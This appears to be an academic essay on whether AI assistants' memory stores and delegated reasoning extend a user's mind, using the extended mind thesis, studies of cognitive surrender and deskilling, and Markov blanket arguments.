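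The software then puts these entries into the prompt, together with its standing instructions and the question, and the model writes an answer. *How to build AI agents with long-term memory*, a developers' guide to Google's service, uses a tool that does this at the start of every turn. Claude also uses retrieval-augmented generation to search past chats. ChatGPT looks for personal context only when it is likely to improve the answer, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, which doesn't explain how the matching works.

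Retrieval can fail even when the fact is stored. When Smart and colleagues cut the books and articles into paragraphs, Digital Andy could answer a question about Clark's cat, Lolo. When they cut the same texts into long sections, it failed to retrieve even the fact that Clark had a cat. The vector for a long section reflects the section's general subject, so one sentence about a cat hardly changes the vector.

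### Viewing, editing and deleting

Claude's users can open a list of topics and read, change or delete each one. Their corrections apply to every later conversation. ChatGPT's users can correct a summary, but it may omit things that ChatGPT can still use. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT bring up a subject less often but doesn't delete the source. To remove a fact completely, a user has to delete the saved memory and the chat it came from, then remove the fact from any files and connected apps. OpenAI may still keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days.

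So Noreen's 18 cents may be in a saved entry, an old chat and an email from the museum, whereas Otto wrote down the museum's address only once. If her belief is in the store, the intruder changed it only if the assistant would use the altered copy for its next answer.

### The conditions, one at a time

Noreen seems to pass the test of constant use, since she no longer quotes a rate without asking her assistant. But constant use of the assistant doesn't guarantee constant use of its store, which is consulted by the retrieval step rather than by Noreen. In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) gave AI agents a store that answered in about a ten-thousandth of a second. The agents wrote up to 17 items into it during a task but read from it only once per run, eight items at a time. In the basic version of the set-up, every fact that an agent failed to recall was in the store. Khan and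 Lipizzi conclude that speed makes a store eligible to be part of an agent's memory, but that it becomes part only if the system is built to consult it. They studied software agents, but the point also applies to people. Noreen's rate passes the test because she asks about it every week, while a note from September that is unrelated to anything she has asked since isn't helping her.

For someone who relies on an assistant's memory, easy access depends mostly on reliability, since waiting a few seconds is no worse than leafing through a notebook. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own figures for factual recall, which rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026. ChatGPT therefore still fails about one time in six on that test. Otto surely does better with a page he wrote himself, though Inga might not with her biological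 memory. Nobody has proposed how reliable recall must be to count as easy access.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that language models are too often wrong, and too confident when they are, for anyone to accept their output unchecked. A person who uses one well therefore fails the condition of automatic endorsement, and the model is "consulted, not extended". This objection is convincing for a diagnosis or a legal citation, where the model supplies the content, but less so for stored memory, where most of the content came from the user. Dash and colleagues found that 84% of the entries were directly grounded in what the person had told ChatGPT. However, a remembered rate and a guessed one look alike on the screen, and although ChatGPT sometimes lists its sources under an answer, the list may be incomplete. Noreen accepts whatever she reads about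 her own affairs, so the condition holds as a description of her behaviour, for guesses as well as memories.

The remaining condition is past endorsement. Users explicitly requested only 4% of entries, but a user can endorse a fact without approving the entry that records it. Noreen believed what she told the assistant about the 18 cents, and the entry exists because she said it. That is close to what Clark and Chalmers asked for, even though she never saw the assistant write it down. The condition does exclude conclusions the assistant has drawn by itself. More than half of the entries that Dash and colleagues examined contained psychological information, and one of their examples records a fear of failure over major career decisions. The user may have said as much, or ChatGPT may have inferred it from a few anxious messages, in which case the user never endorsed it.

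### What Otto's notebook doesn't do

Otto writes his own notebook entries, chooses which page to read, and finds the same words there each time. Noreen's assistant writes her entries for her, usually without telling her (Claude shows a notice only when it saves something sensitive), and chooses which ones to bring back. It also rewords an entry each time it recalls one, because the model composes a new sentence. "The museum agreed to 18 cents" can come back as "your rate is 18 cents", which is a different claim because it leaves out the museum.

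These differences count less heavily against the store because human memory doesn't work like a notebook. Inga's brain stored the museum's address without her deciding to, and it selects which memories come to mind without showing her the others. Psychologists have long thought that remembering partly rebuilds the past instead of replaying it. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) stresses how much of this rebuilding happens in conversation, where a friend's questions draw attention to some parts of an event and let others fade. Dreaming even answers Terry Dartnall's complaint that ink is inert, since it changes ChatGPT's entries when nobody is recalling them.

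Under the parity principle, selecting, writing and rewording memories out of the user's sight doesn't disqualify the assistant's store, because a brain does the same. These features do weaken the case under Sutton's complementarity principle, since a store that revises itself loses the steadiness that made a page a useful complement to a brain. The store also differs from a brain in how it selects memories. What Inga's brain retains depends on what she noticed and cared about, while what Noreen's assistant retains depends partly on a list of topics that a company drew up. Software also starts the search on Noreen's behalf, which raises the agency problem discussed in the next section.

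A healthy brain has no counterpart to the provider's power over the store. When Anthropic moved its users to the new kind of memory in 2026, it told those who thought Claude had forgotten something that they could export the old version until September 9 and paste the missing part back in. On its plans for organisations, if an owner switches memory off, every member's entries are deleted immediately. According to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)*, merging a personal account with an employer's workspace also merges the memories. A stroke or surgery can also wipe out memories, but it does so by injuring the brain, whereas these changes are routine administration.

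The provider's ability to rewrite the store probably doesn't by itself exclude it from Noreen's mind, just as the risk of theft didn't exclude Otto's notebook. The store would be too unreliable to qualify if the provider rewrote its users' records every month. If the provider rarely does so, Noreen still has a memory, though one that is easier to lose than Otto's.

### When the user remembers the fact as well

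Unlike Otto, Noreen may well remember the 18 cents herself. Does the store still extend her mind if her brain holds the same fact?

Smart, Clowes and Clark encountered what they call the *redundancy problem* when they tested Digital Andy. They switched retrieval off and asked the model who Otto was, and it replied with a remark about the Germanic origin of the name. When they told it to impersonate Clark, still without retrieval, it correctly identified Otto as the man with the notebook. The model had evidently learned about Clark's work in training, so it already contained some of the information that the store supplied.

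To see whether it matters for people, they change the story of Inga. She still remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, but she now carries a notebook and looks the address up in it, as Otto does. In their view, her notebook extends her mind as much as his does. They compare her to someone who multiplies 777 by 999 on paper. If that is extended thinking, it still is when the person could have done it in her head. They add that Inga's belief must depend on the notebook entry, which it doesn't if she reads the page but ignores it and relies on her own memory.

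That seems right about each occasion when Inga looks something up, but it is less clear what it implies between occasions, when a standing belief is supposed to persist. While Noreen sleeps, 18 is both in her brain and in the store, and it is more natural to conclude that she has the belief twice. The restriction might suggest instead that her belief is only wherever she would look in the morning. But if she would look in the store, her own perfectly good memory of the figure would not be a belief of hers, which is hard to accept. If she does have the belief twice, the intruder's edit leaves the copy in her brain intact and puts a conflicting figure in the store. She relies on her brain's copy if she reads 15 and thinks "that can't be right", and on the store's if she reads out 15 to the museum.

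### A false entry that nobody planted

An entry can be wrong even if no intruder has tampered with it. A reporter at Axios asked ChatGPT for a portrait based on what it remembered, and the portrait showed a wedding ring, although the reporter's marriage was over. The reporter noticed the error at once, but Noreen might not notice one in her assistant's memory. Suppose that in September she asked her assistant to help a friend, also a translator, word a quote for legal work at 16 cents. The assistant mistook the figure for Noreen's own rate and saved it, though she had never set a rate for legal work. When a law firm asks for her rate in October, she looks it up and keeps quoting 16 cents until December.

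If constant use, easy access and automatic endorsement are enough for belief, she has believed since September that she charges 16 cents for legal work, even though the thought first crossed her mind weeks later. Some people will find that absurd. Requiring past endorsement avoids this result, since she hadn't endorsed the figure in September. But the requirement is hard to apply to October, when she has consciously accepted the figure but the entry isn't there because she accepted it. Dreaming complicates this further, because the next revision draws on her chats with the assistant about the law firm. By December, the entry may be there partly because she accepted it in October.

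Osler's account fits this loop well. Osler treats thinking with AI as spread across person and system to varying degrees, and argues that when a system's error becomes established in such a process, the false belief belongs to the whole process. Embedded cognition gives a simpler account, in which Noreen acquired a false belief in October by reading something false, her brain has probably stored it since, and the entry is only its cause. Gertler would count the belief as strictly part of Noreen's mind only while she is thinking about it.

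The case favours keeping some form of the past endorsement condition for any store that writes its own entries. Subliminal beliefs made Clark and Chalmers doubt the condition, but those beliefs at least come from something the person saw or heard, while the 16-cent figure came from a mistake about whose rate it was.

### One store, several people

Google's Memory Bank labels every entry with a *scope*. It merges entries that have the same scope and retrieves them together. The scope is usually one user's ID, but a developer could assign a single scope to a couple. Some workplace products already include shared memories. Kindo keeps a private memory for each user and a memory for each agent, which all of that agent's users share once an administrator and the agent's author have both agreed.

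Suppose Noreen and her husband, Daniel, share an assistant's memory store. On Tuesday, while she is at work, he tells the assistant that her father now takes his evening pill at nine instead of eight. The software finds a contradiction and deletes Noreen's entry without her knowledge. If a stored belief doesn't require past endorsement, Noreen believed that morning that the pill was due at eight and believes that afternoon that it is due at nine, because Daniel told the assistant so. If endorsement is required, the new entry is Daniel's belief but not yet Noreen's, and she has lost her old belief unless her brain has kept it. Under embedded cognition, the store works like a note on the fridge. Daniel believes the pill is due at nine, and Noreen still believes it is due at eight if she remembers that time.

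The belief might also belong to the couple. Psychologists use the term *transactive memory* for the way long-married couples piece together an event, each adding details the other lacks. Osler describes the result as a memory that resides in both people and can't be reduced to either. But such couples also check and correct each other as they talk. Noreen and Daniel didn't do this on Tuesday, because the software resolved their disagreement before either of them knew there was one.

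Individual belief is even less plausible when a work team shares the store. Suppose the translators at an agency share one, and an entry from a colleague who has since left records that a certain client insists on British spelling. A new translator joins and relies on the store from her first day. Without the past endorsement condition, she soon believes thousands of things about clients she has never heard of, which is the same absurd result as in the case of Telo and his phone book. If the condition applies, perhaps nobody now at the agency believes that the client wants British spelling, although any of them would act on it. The agency's records contain the fact, as a filing cabinet might, and a translator comes to believe it when she reads and accepts it.

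## Delegated reasoning and assistants that act unprompted

Besides storing her rate, Noreen's assistant multiplies it by a word count, estimates whether she has time for a job, and drafts the reply to the client. The model does these three tasks, and the case for counting the stored memory as part of her mind doesn't transfer to the model, because most of what is in the memory came from Noreen and almost nothing in the model did.

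Clark and Chalmers wrote the trust-and-glue conditions for stored beliefs, but reasoning is a process, so the parity principle is a better starting point. Suppose the museum offers Noreen a 6,400-word catalogue, and the assistant works out that the fee at 18 cents a word is $1,152. The same multiplication would count as thinking if she did it in her head, so by the parity principle it counts as cognitive in the model too. But the principle doesn't settle whether the thinking is Noreen's, since an accountant's mental arithmetic is cognitive without being part of her client's thinking.

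Noreen's share of the work varies. With a *checked step*, she checks the assistant's multiplication before quoting $1,152. With an *accepted conclusion*, she asks whether she can finish the catalogue by the 20th, the assistant compares the catalogue's length with her calendar and answers yes, and she promises the museum that date without checking the reasoning. With a *handed-over goal*, she tells the assistant to fill January with work, and it chooses the jobs and settles the deadlines. With an *unprompted action*, the assistant notices that a client hasn't paid an October invoice and sends a reminder without being asked.

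If Noreen redoes the multiplication, her own brain has done all the reasoning the answer needs, so everyone can agree that the fee is her conclusion, whether or not the model is part of her mind. Whether it is part of her mind matters more for the date, which she accepted without checking. Only the model compared the catalogue with the calendar, so if that comparison wasn't Noreen's reasoning, she promised a date without having reasoned about it.

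### The agency problem

Smart and colleagues found a difficulty with delegation when they asked whether Digital Andy, their Clark chatbot, was itself an extended system. They compared the GPT model to Otto and the database of Clark's writings to his notebook. But unlike Otto, who opens his notebook himself, the model does not initiate the search of its database.

When someone asks Digital Andy a question, a separate program called the Digital Andy App retrieves passages, sends the model a finished prompt and displays its answer. The model therefore neither starts the search nor chooses the passages, whereas Otto consults his notebook because he wants to see an exhibition. This is the *agency problem*, the doubt about whether a resource extends someone's mind if they do not start or direct its use.

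The problem also removes the reason for treating the model as what is extended. The process begins and ends with the App, which uses the model for one step. Smart and colleagues point out that one could just as well describe the model as part of the App's extended processing. They conclude that Digital Andy doesn't qualify as an extended system.

Smart and colleagues also asked Digital Andy about a case in which a man called George retrieves information for Otto. Its response was that Otto's mind could still be extended. They are willing to accept this if George responds to Otto's requests, or watches him closely enough to anticipate what he needs. It would still make sense to say that Otto believes the museum is on 53rd Street, since that would predict where he goes. But unlike George, who works for Otto, the App doesn't work for the model.

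According to a footnote, the authors disagree about how much the agency problem matters, and the paper gives the view of its lead author, Paul Smart. Clark is one of the two co-authors, so the verdict on Digital Andy may not be Clark's.

The agency problem also depends on how engineers build the system. In *active retrieval*, the model drafts an answer, uses the probabilities it gave to the draft's words to estimate whether its answer will be good, and searches the outside store only if the estimate is low. *Agentic* models go further and use search and other services without explicit instructions. Smart and colleagues think such designs avoid the agency problem. Dots and Muse, which start tasks on their own, are agentic in this sense.

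### Who extends whom

Smart and colleagues were asking about models, so applying their reasoning to users is a further inference. On that reasoning, an agentic model avoids the agency problem because it starts the process itself, but this means Noreen doesn't start it. As her assistant takes more initiative, it becomes more plausible as an extended system in its own right but less plausible as an extension of her.

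Suppose the assistant reads Noreen's mail, finds the unpaid invoice, drafts a reminder and asks her to approve it. She taps a button and the assistant sends the email. The process begins and ends with the assistant, which calls on Noreen for one step in the middle, just as the App calls on the model. By the same reasoning, Noreen could be part of the assistant's extended processing. Smart has written elsewhere about *human-extended machine cognition*, in which people are the outside resource that extends a machine. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* presents the idea as valuable partly because people and machines can contribute different things. Noreen may know, for example, that the client is in hospital and the reminder should wait.

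Still, a rule that Noreen must start every process would exclude too much. A name Inga couldn't recall at lunch may come to her hours after she stopped trying to remember it, and nobody doubts that her own memory produced it. George may also act unasked, provided he anticipates what Otto needs. Who starts a process seems to matter less than whether it serves the person's purposes and whether she can stop it.

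By that standard, a note on Noreen's screen about the unpaid invoice is much like a thought that comes to her unprompted. Sending the email is different, because when a thought comes to Inga in the shower, she usually has a moment to decide against acting on it. During proactive research, OpenAI's Dots can read but not send, so their users still have that moment.

Habits are the closest thing in ordinary life to an assistant's unprompted actions. A man who means to stop at the shop may drive straight home out of habit, and the mistake is still his, because he formed the habit by driving home on purpose many times. If Noreen approved a dozen similar reminders and then told the assistant to stop asking, the thirteenth would resemble a habit of hers. But if the assistant sends its first reminder because a default setting allows it, there is no such history, and the provider chose the setting.

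### Extenders and second agents

In 2019, José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold proposed the idea of *AI extenders*. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues explain in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (2025) that an extender gives its user a new ability while remaining a non-autonomous part of a larger whole. Hernández-Orallo and Vold write A[E] for an agent with an extender and A+E for an agent working alongside a separate system. Telakivi and colleagues give the example of a taxi driver who always has her navigation app on, follows it without question when all seems well, and could hardly find her way without it. She and the app count as a single extended navigator, whereas a delivery robot is an autonomous system because it finds its own way.

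Margondai and colleagues think that a well-used language model fails the condition of automatic endorsement, so they prefer the idea of extenders, which drops that condition. An extender can be part of Noreen's thinking even if she checks what it produces, but it can't be autonomous. Her assistant may therefore be an extender when it multiplies her fee, but it looks more like the E in A+E when it fills January on her behalf. She may use the same product both ways in one morning.

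An assistant that has been given a goal is naturally compared to a secretary. An employer who says "fill January" may have to honour the jobs her secretary accepts, but the secretary chose them. Acting in someone's name doesn't make the actor part of that person's mind. Clark and Chalmers did mention that a secretary might extend someone's mind, but by keeping that person's beliefs, not by making decisions. The comparison is imperfect, because a secretary has beliefs and interests of her own, and people dispute whether an AI assistant has any. Those who think it has none can still call it a separate system, but they must then accept that some of Noreen's January commitments came from choices that no mind made.

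Telakivi and colleagues imagine a similar case in which Reko, a busy father, gets an assistant that plans his day, suggests replies and sometimes advises him to give up a task. After some time he feels that he is no longer in charge of his decisions. They find it more intuitive to say that Reko is a moral agent whom the technology is suppressing than to count the assistant as part of him. Another character, Riku, can't read people's emotions without the help of a helmet that detects them. Telakivi and colleagues do include the helmet in the system that makes him a moral agent in those situations.

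They reason that what makes up an agent is a separate question from what makes up a thinking process. If certain capacities make someone a moral agent, whatever provides those capacities is part of the agent. This may be a sensible way to assign responsibility, but it is a poor test of where a mind ends. An assistant could stop being part of Reko just by becoming bad for him, while a compulsion in his brain that did the same damage would still be part of his mind.

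### Finishing someone else's sentence

Some help is more intimate than a secretary's. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2025) describes someone at a conference who can't find the word for what is wrong with Gilles Deleuze's writing. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker accepts it and finishes the sentence. The speaker already held the opinion, and the word became theirs when they accepted it.

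When generative AI makes such contributions, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call the process *midtended cognition*. It lies between what a person intends and what outside material adds. They count the AI's contribution as part of the person's own creative process, but they consider it closer to thinking with another person than to Otto's use of his notebook.

They argue that the trust-and-glue conditions are often inadequate for generative tools, because the conditions assume that the outside resource originates nothing. With a passive tool, smooth use is a sign that the tool responds only to its user. Pérez-Verdugo's counterexample is a smart racket that adjusts a player's movements. Playing with it may feel effortless, but the racket predicts the stroke and alters it to an extent the player isn't fully aware of.

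Midtended cognition works on a smaller scale than conversation, where people exchange complete remarks. An example is Noreen typing "the deadline is rather" and accepting the suggestion "tight". If the assistant gives her a finished letter, the exchange is closer to conversation. Even with a single word, accepting the suggestion may not be enough to make the thought hers. If she accepts "unreasonable" instead, she has made a complaint that she may not have had in mind. A later section covers experiments in which AI suggestions shifted people's opinions.

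Clark is less concerned with such divisions. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* presents the human habit of building hybrid thinking systems as a reason to rethink both the threats and the promises of AI. But he doesn't advise people to trust whatever AI produces. The You On AI Encyclopedia entry *Extended Cognitive Hygiene* credits him with that term and quotes him as writing that individuals must become "better estimators of what to trust and when". It adds that employers matter too, since rewarding volume over judgement makes good habits harder to keep.

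### Accepting wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how well people judge what to trust. They used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind more easily than the right one. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

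In the first of three experiments, 359 people each tried seven puzzles. A control group of 121 worked alone, and the other 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation. Participants with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

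Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, meaning that a person adopts an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which the person delegates a task but keeps thinking about the result. Noreen's checking of the fee is an example of cognitive offloading, while her promising the museum the 20th is an example of cognitive surrender.

The figure of 79.8% exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have reached the same wrong answers without it. A fairer comparison is with the control group, who worked alone and solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, so access to a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points on average. But they consulted it on only 52.8% of the puzzles where it was wrong. If access made no difference on the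 others, consulting it lowered accuracy by about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528).

The chatbot also made people more confident. Participants with access to it rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, against 65 in the control group, and those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while people who scored higher on an intelligence test were less likely to. The pattern persisted in the later experiments, which added time pressure or combined payment for correct answers with immediate feedback.

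Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of Shaw and Nave's own business school, reports their claim that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Experiments with seven puzzles and a rigged chatbot can't establish anything so general. The participants also weren't necessarily foolish to trust the chatbot, since an ordinary assistant of late 2026 would rarely fail such puzzles, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy.

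Experts face this risk too. Margondai and colleagues describe a study in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. The drop was smaller for more experienced radiologists, but it still occurred.

### Working without the assistant

Relying on an assistant may also change what people can do alone. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people for three randomised experiments. In the first, participants solved fraction problems such as 5/6 − 1/3. One group had a sidebar with GPT-5, which had been given the solutions, for the first 12 problems, then lost access without warning for the last three. A control group worked alone throughout.

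On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues interpret skipping as a lack of persistence.

Some of this difference probably came from how they selected participants. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by asking for the answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. For the second experiment, they tested everyone's skill beforehand, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6 (71% in the AI group and 77% in the control group). The gap in skipping, 10% against 7%, was small enough to be due to chance.

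Liu and colleagues also asked the AI group in the second experiment how they had used it:

| Use of the AI | Share of AI group | Solved afterwards | Skipped afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for direct answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group, no AI available | – | 77% | 7% |

Participants chose how to use the AI, so these figures can't show that asking for answers caused the decline. The groups didn't differ significantly on the test beforehand, but people who ignored the AI went on to do better than people who never had it, which suggests that the groups differed in other ways.

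A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a clearer difference. The AI group solved 76% of the final questions and skipped 8%, compared with 89% and 1% in the control group. All three experiments lasted about a quarter of an hour and tested people immediately after they lost access to the AI, so they don't show whether the effect lasts or builds up.

The control group also took the test without AI and did better, so using the AI seems to have changed the participants themselves, if only for a few minutes. This counts against an objection that a supporter of the extended mind thesis might raise, that testing people without the AI is like testing Otto without his notebook.

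In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues expect people who offload a task entirely to learn it less well, or to lose the skill if they already have it. They think basic abilities such as working memory and attention may be less affected, since even training designed to improve them has little general effect. In a study they describe, high-school students practised mathematics with an AI tool that could solve the problems for them. These students did better in practice than students who worked without AI, but worse in a later test without it. Students whose AI tutor questioned them instead of giving answers did no worse in the test than those who had practised without AI.

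There is less evidence about skills people already have. Cash and colleagues cite a study of endoscopists who found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of patients before an AI detection tool was introduced, and in 22.4% afterwards when working without it. Margondai and colleagues list several published objections to the study: it covered only 19 endoscopists, the patients in the two periods differed, and the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy didn't fall significantly. They also cite reviews of classroom research in which calculators improved students' skills.

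If Noreen loses the ability to plan her own workload, she will become more like Otto. But Otto needed his notebook because of a disease, while Noreen would need the assistant partly because it had weakened her planning. Her greater reliance on it would also help it meet the condition of constant use, which would strengthen the case for counting it as part of her mind.

### Automatic endorsement as a condition and as an error

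Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind partly because he automatically endorses what he finds in it. Shaw and Nave, drawing on their experiments, warn against much the same behaviour, which they call surrender. Checking an assistant's answers therefore avoids this mistake but weakens the case that the assistant is part of the user's mind. Klein and Klein (2025), in *The extended hollowed mind*, trace a similar conflict to the technology itself. AI's ability to synthesise and evaluate makes it a powerful extender of the mind, but also lets users skip the effort through which they would learn to do both themselves.

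One reply is that minds can have unreliable parts. Shaw and Nave's control group got more than half the puzzles wrong without help, presumably often by trusting a hunch. A hunch is part of a person's thinking even if she doesn't check it. On this view, surrender is also part of the user's own thinking, even though it is bad thinking.

The reply works against anyone who would exclude the model from the user's mind just because people trust it too much, but it gives no reason to include the model. A hunch belongs to a person because her brain produced it, whether or not she trusts it. Gertler's Elsa accepted her demon's thoughts without effort, and they still seemed to come from outside her. Automatic endorsement of an answer is therefore weak evidence about whose reasoning produced it.

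Margondai and colleagues would instead recognise two kinds of extension. A notebook extends its user through automatic endorsement, while an AI extender requires calibrated trust, which means relying on it as much as it deserves. Calibrated trust is close to Clark's advice about estimating what to trust, and it doesn't require checking every answer. Noreen might test the assistant for a month and find that its arithmetic is always right but its estimates of her working speed are often wrong. She might then endorse its sums automatically, and with good grounds.

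People often misjudge how much to trust an assistant, trusting it either too much or too little. Shaw and Nave's participants were no less confident after receiving more wrong answers. Margondai and colleagues report a study in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, hardly better than the 74% of physicians without it, while the model alone scored 92%. To judge an assistant's estimates, Noreen also needs some ability to make her own, and she may lose that kind of skill by delegating.

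Calibrated trust could still make the $1,152 a result of Noreen's own extended thinking, and perhaps the promise about the 20th too, if she has good grounds for trusting the estimate. It is less able to do this for the jobs in January or the reminder about the invoice, because the assistant took the jobs and sent the email before she had a chance to accept or reject its conclusions. Approving of them afterwards doesn't make the reasoning hers.

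## Statistical tests for where a person ends

Clark and Gertler could watch Noreen and her assistant for a year, agree about everything that happened, and still disagree about where her mind ends. Some researchers hope to settle such questions by measuring how strongly the variables in a system depend on one another, then calculating where one thing ends and its surroundings begin.

### What a Markov blanket is

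A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside and outside of a system statistically independent. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the idea to simplify calculations. To estimate one variable in a network of a hundred, a program needs only the few in that variable's blanket.

Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, write η for the external states, b for the blanket and μ for the internal states. The blanket has to satisfy this condition:

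p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) × p(μ | b)

It follows that p(μ | b, η) = p(μ | b), which means that someone who already knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside.

Suppose the museum chooses between two deadlines, the 20th and the 27th, with equal probability, and emails its choice to Noreen. The email gives the wrong date one time in ten, and she misreads it one time in ten. The three variables form a chain:

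deadline → email → belief

Noreen's belief matches the deadline 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for when the two errors cancel out). The mutual information between deadline and belief, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, is therefore about 0.32 bits. But if the email gives the 20th, she believes the deadline is the 20th with probability 0.9, whichever date the museum chose. Once you know what the email says, knowing the deadline doesn't help you predict her belief, so the email is a Markov blanket between them.

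Da Costa and colleagues give a version with continuous quantities. A matrix with the rows (2, 1, 0), (1, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 2) records the direct ties among the outside, the blanket and the inside. The zeros in the corners mean the outside and the inside have no direct tie. They still have a correlation of about 0.33, but only through the blanket.

Noreen also acts on the world, so a blanket around her needs two kinds of states. *Sensory states* carry influence from outside the blanket to inside it, and *active states* carry influence in the other direction. With the narrow boundary, her sensory states would include activity in her retinas, and her active states would include activity in the muscles that move her fingers as she types. With the wide boundary, the sensory states would include emails arriving in her account, and the active states would include the emails her assistant sends.

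### The dispute over the mind's blanket

The division into sensory and active states comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston. His *free-energy principle* holds that living things persist by avoiding "surprising" states, meaning states that are not typical for them. A human, for example, keeps a body temperature near 36.6°C. Many of the principle's supporters regard a Markov blanket as the real edge of a living thing, and their usual example is the cell membrane.

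Supporters who apply the idea to minds disagree about where the blanket lies. Facchin sets out the two main positions in *Extended predictive minds*. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy places the blanket near the edge of the nervous system. He holds that the mind begins where the sense receptors deliver input and ends mainly in the spinal cord, where the brain's predictions about movement take effect. The philosophers Michael Kirchhoff and Julian Kiverstein reply that blankets can lie inside one another, as cells lie inside organs, and that the mind's blanket can move outward to include tools.

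Common sense seems to favour Hohwy. *3. The Markov Blanketed Mind*, a post about Kirchhoff and Kiverstein's book on extended consciousness, quotes Chalmers's remark that "what precedes perception and what follows action is not truly mental". Noreen has to see her rate on a screen before she can use it, so the record comes before perception. This is a serious difficulty for the extended mind thesis, raised by one of its inventors. Clark answers in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* that living agents have no unique or fixed blanket. If so, reading from the screen can cross the boundary around Noreen's body while staying inside a larger one.

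Facchin points out that Hohwy and his opponents use the same test. Both sides think the mind's blanket encloses whatever keeps surprise low on average and in the long run. Hohwy concludes that only the nervous system of an ordinary organism does this, since combinations of people and tools don't last. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein conclude that an outside resource belongs to the mind if it helps keep surprise low over time.

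The shared test can count too much as part of the mind. Clothes help keep a person's temperature near 36.6°C, and someone could wear a single indestructible outfit for life, but Facchin doubts that anyone would call the outfit part of the wearer's mind. The liver also helps regulate temperature, and most people keep the same one all their lives. The test can also exclude too much. Facchin imagines a child who has part of her brain removed after a head injury and then lives a long life. The removed part did nothing for her in the long run, but before the operation it was surely part of what she thought with.

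The same problem arises with Noreen's assistant, which she has had only since September. Under this test, whether it is part of her mind today might depend on whether she cancels her subscription in the spring.

### Choosing the system first

A more basic difficulty, Facchin argues, is that researchers must choose the variables whose boundary they want before they can find the Markov blanket around them. Using the blanket to discover what belongs to the mind is therefore circular.

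A longer version of the chain makes this clear:

deadline → email → stored entry → screen → belief

If a researcher chooses only Noreen's belief as the inside, the Markov blanket is the screen, but if the inside also includes the stored entry and the screen, the blanket is the email. Both choices satisfy the equation exactly, so the mathematics can't be used to decide which boundary is Noreen's.

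Friston's best-known simulation also depends on such a choice. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* describes how he let particles interact in a simulated "primordial soup" until they formed something like a blob. He took the eight most closely connected particles as the inside and traced the blanket from them. The surrounding particles looked rather like a cell membrane. But he counted only electrochemical influences, ignoring the Newtonian forces that were also in the simulation. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues find no justification for that decision.

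They use the knee-jerk reflex to show another problem. In a simple model, either a doctor's hammer or a command from the patient's brain can make the spinal neurons fire and the leg kick. If the command counts as the inside, its blanket has to include the hammer, because someone who knows that the neurons fired and that the hammer didn't strike can infer that the brain sent a command. In general, a variable's blanket contains its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects.

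Suppose a client of Noreen's receives a payment reminder, which could result from her decision or from a default setting on the provider's server. By the same rule, the default setting is in the blanket of her decision. Knowing the setting helps in estimating what she decided, but it would be strange to treat it as something like one of her muscles.

Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that a Markov blanket's location depends at least partly on the modeller's choices, including which data to use and how finely to divide the system. They distinguish Pearl's blankets, which belong to a model, from Friston's, which are supposed to be boundaries in the world. The success of Pearl's blankets in statistics doesn't establish that Friston's are real boundaries, a claim that needs its own philosophical premises.

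Supporters could reply that the world contains many real blankets and that our interests only determine which one we discuss. Hohwy admits that the choice depends partly on what we want to explain, although he still gives the brain's blanket a special status. But Facchin, who accepts the extended mind thesis, points out that studying only the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, doesn't show that the mind is only the hippocampus. Whatever reason we had for preferring one blanket would settle where the mind ends, and the blanket itself would add nothing.

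### Boundaries between users and computers

In *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024) propose using Markov blankets to study people and their software. In one of their models, the user and the computer each have a blanket, and each is part of the other's environment. They also accept that a skilled user's boundary may extend to include tools.

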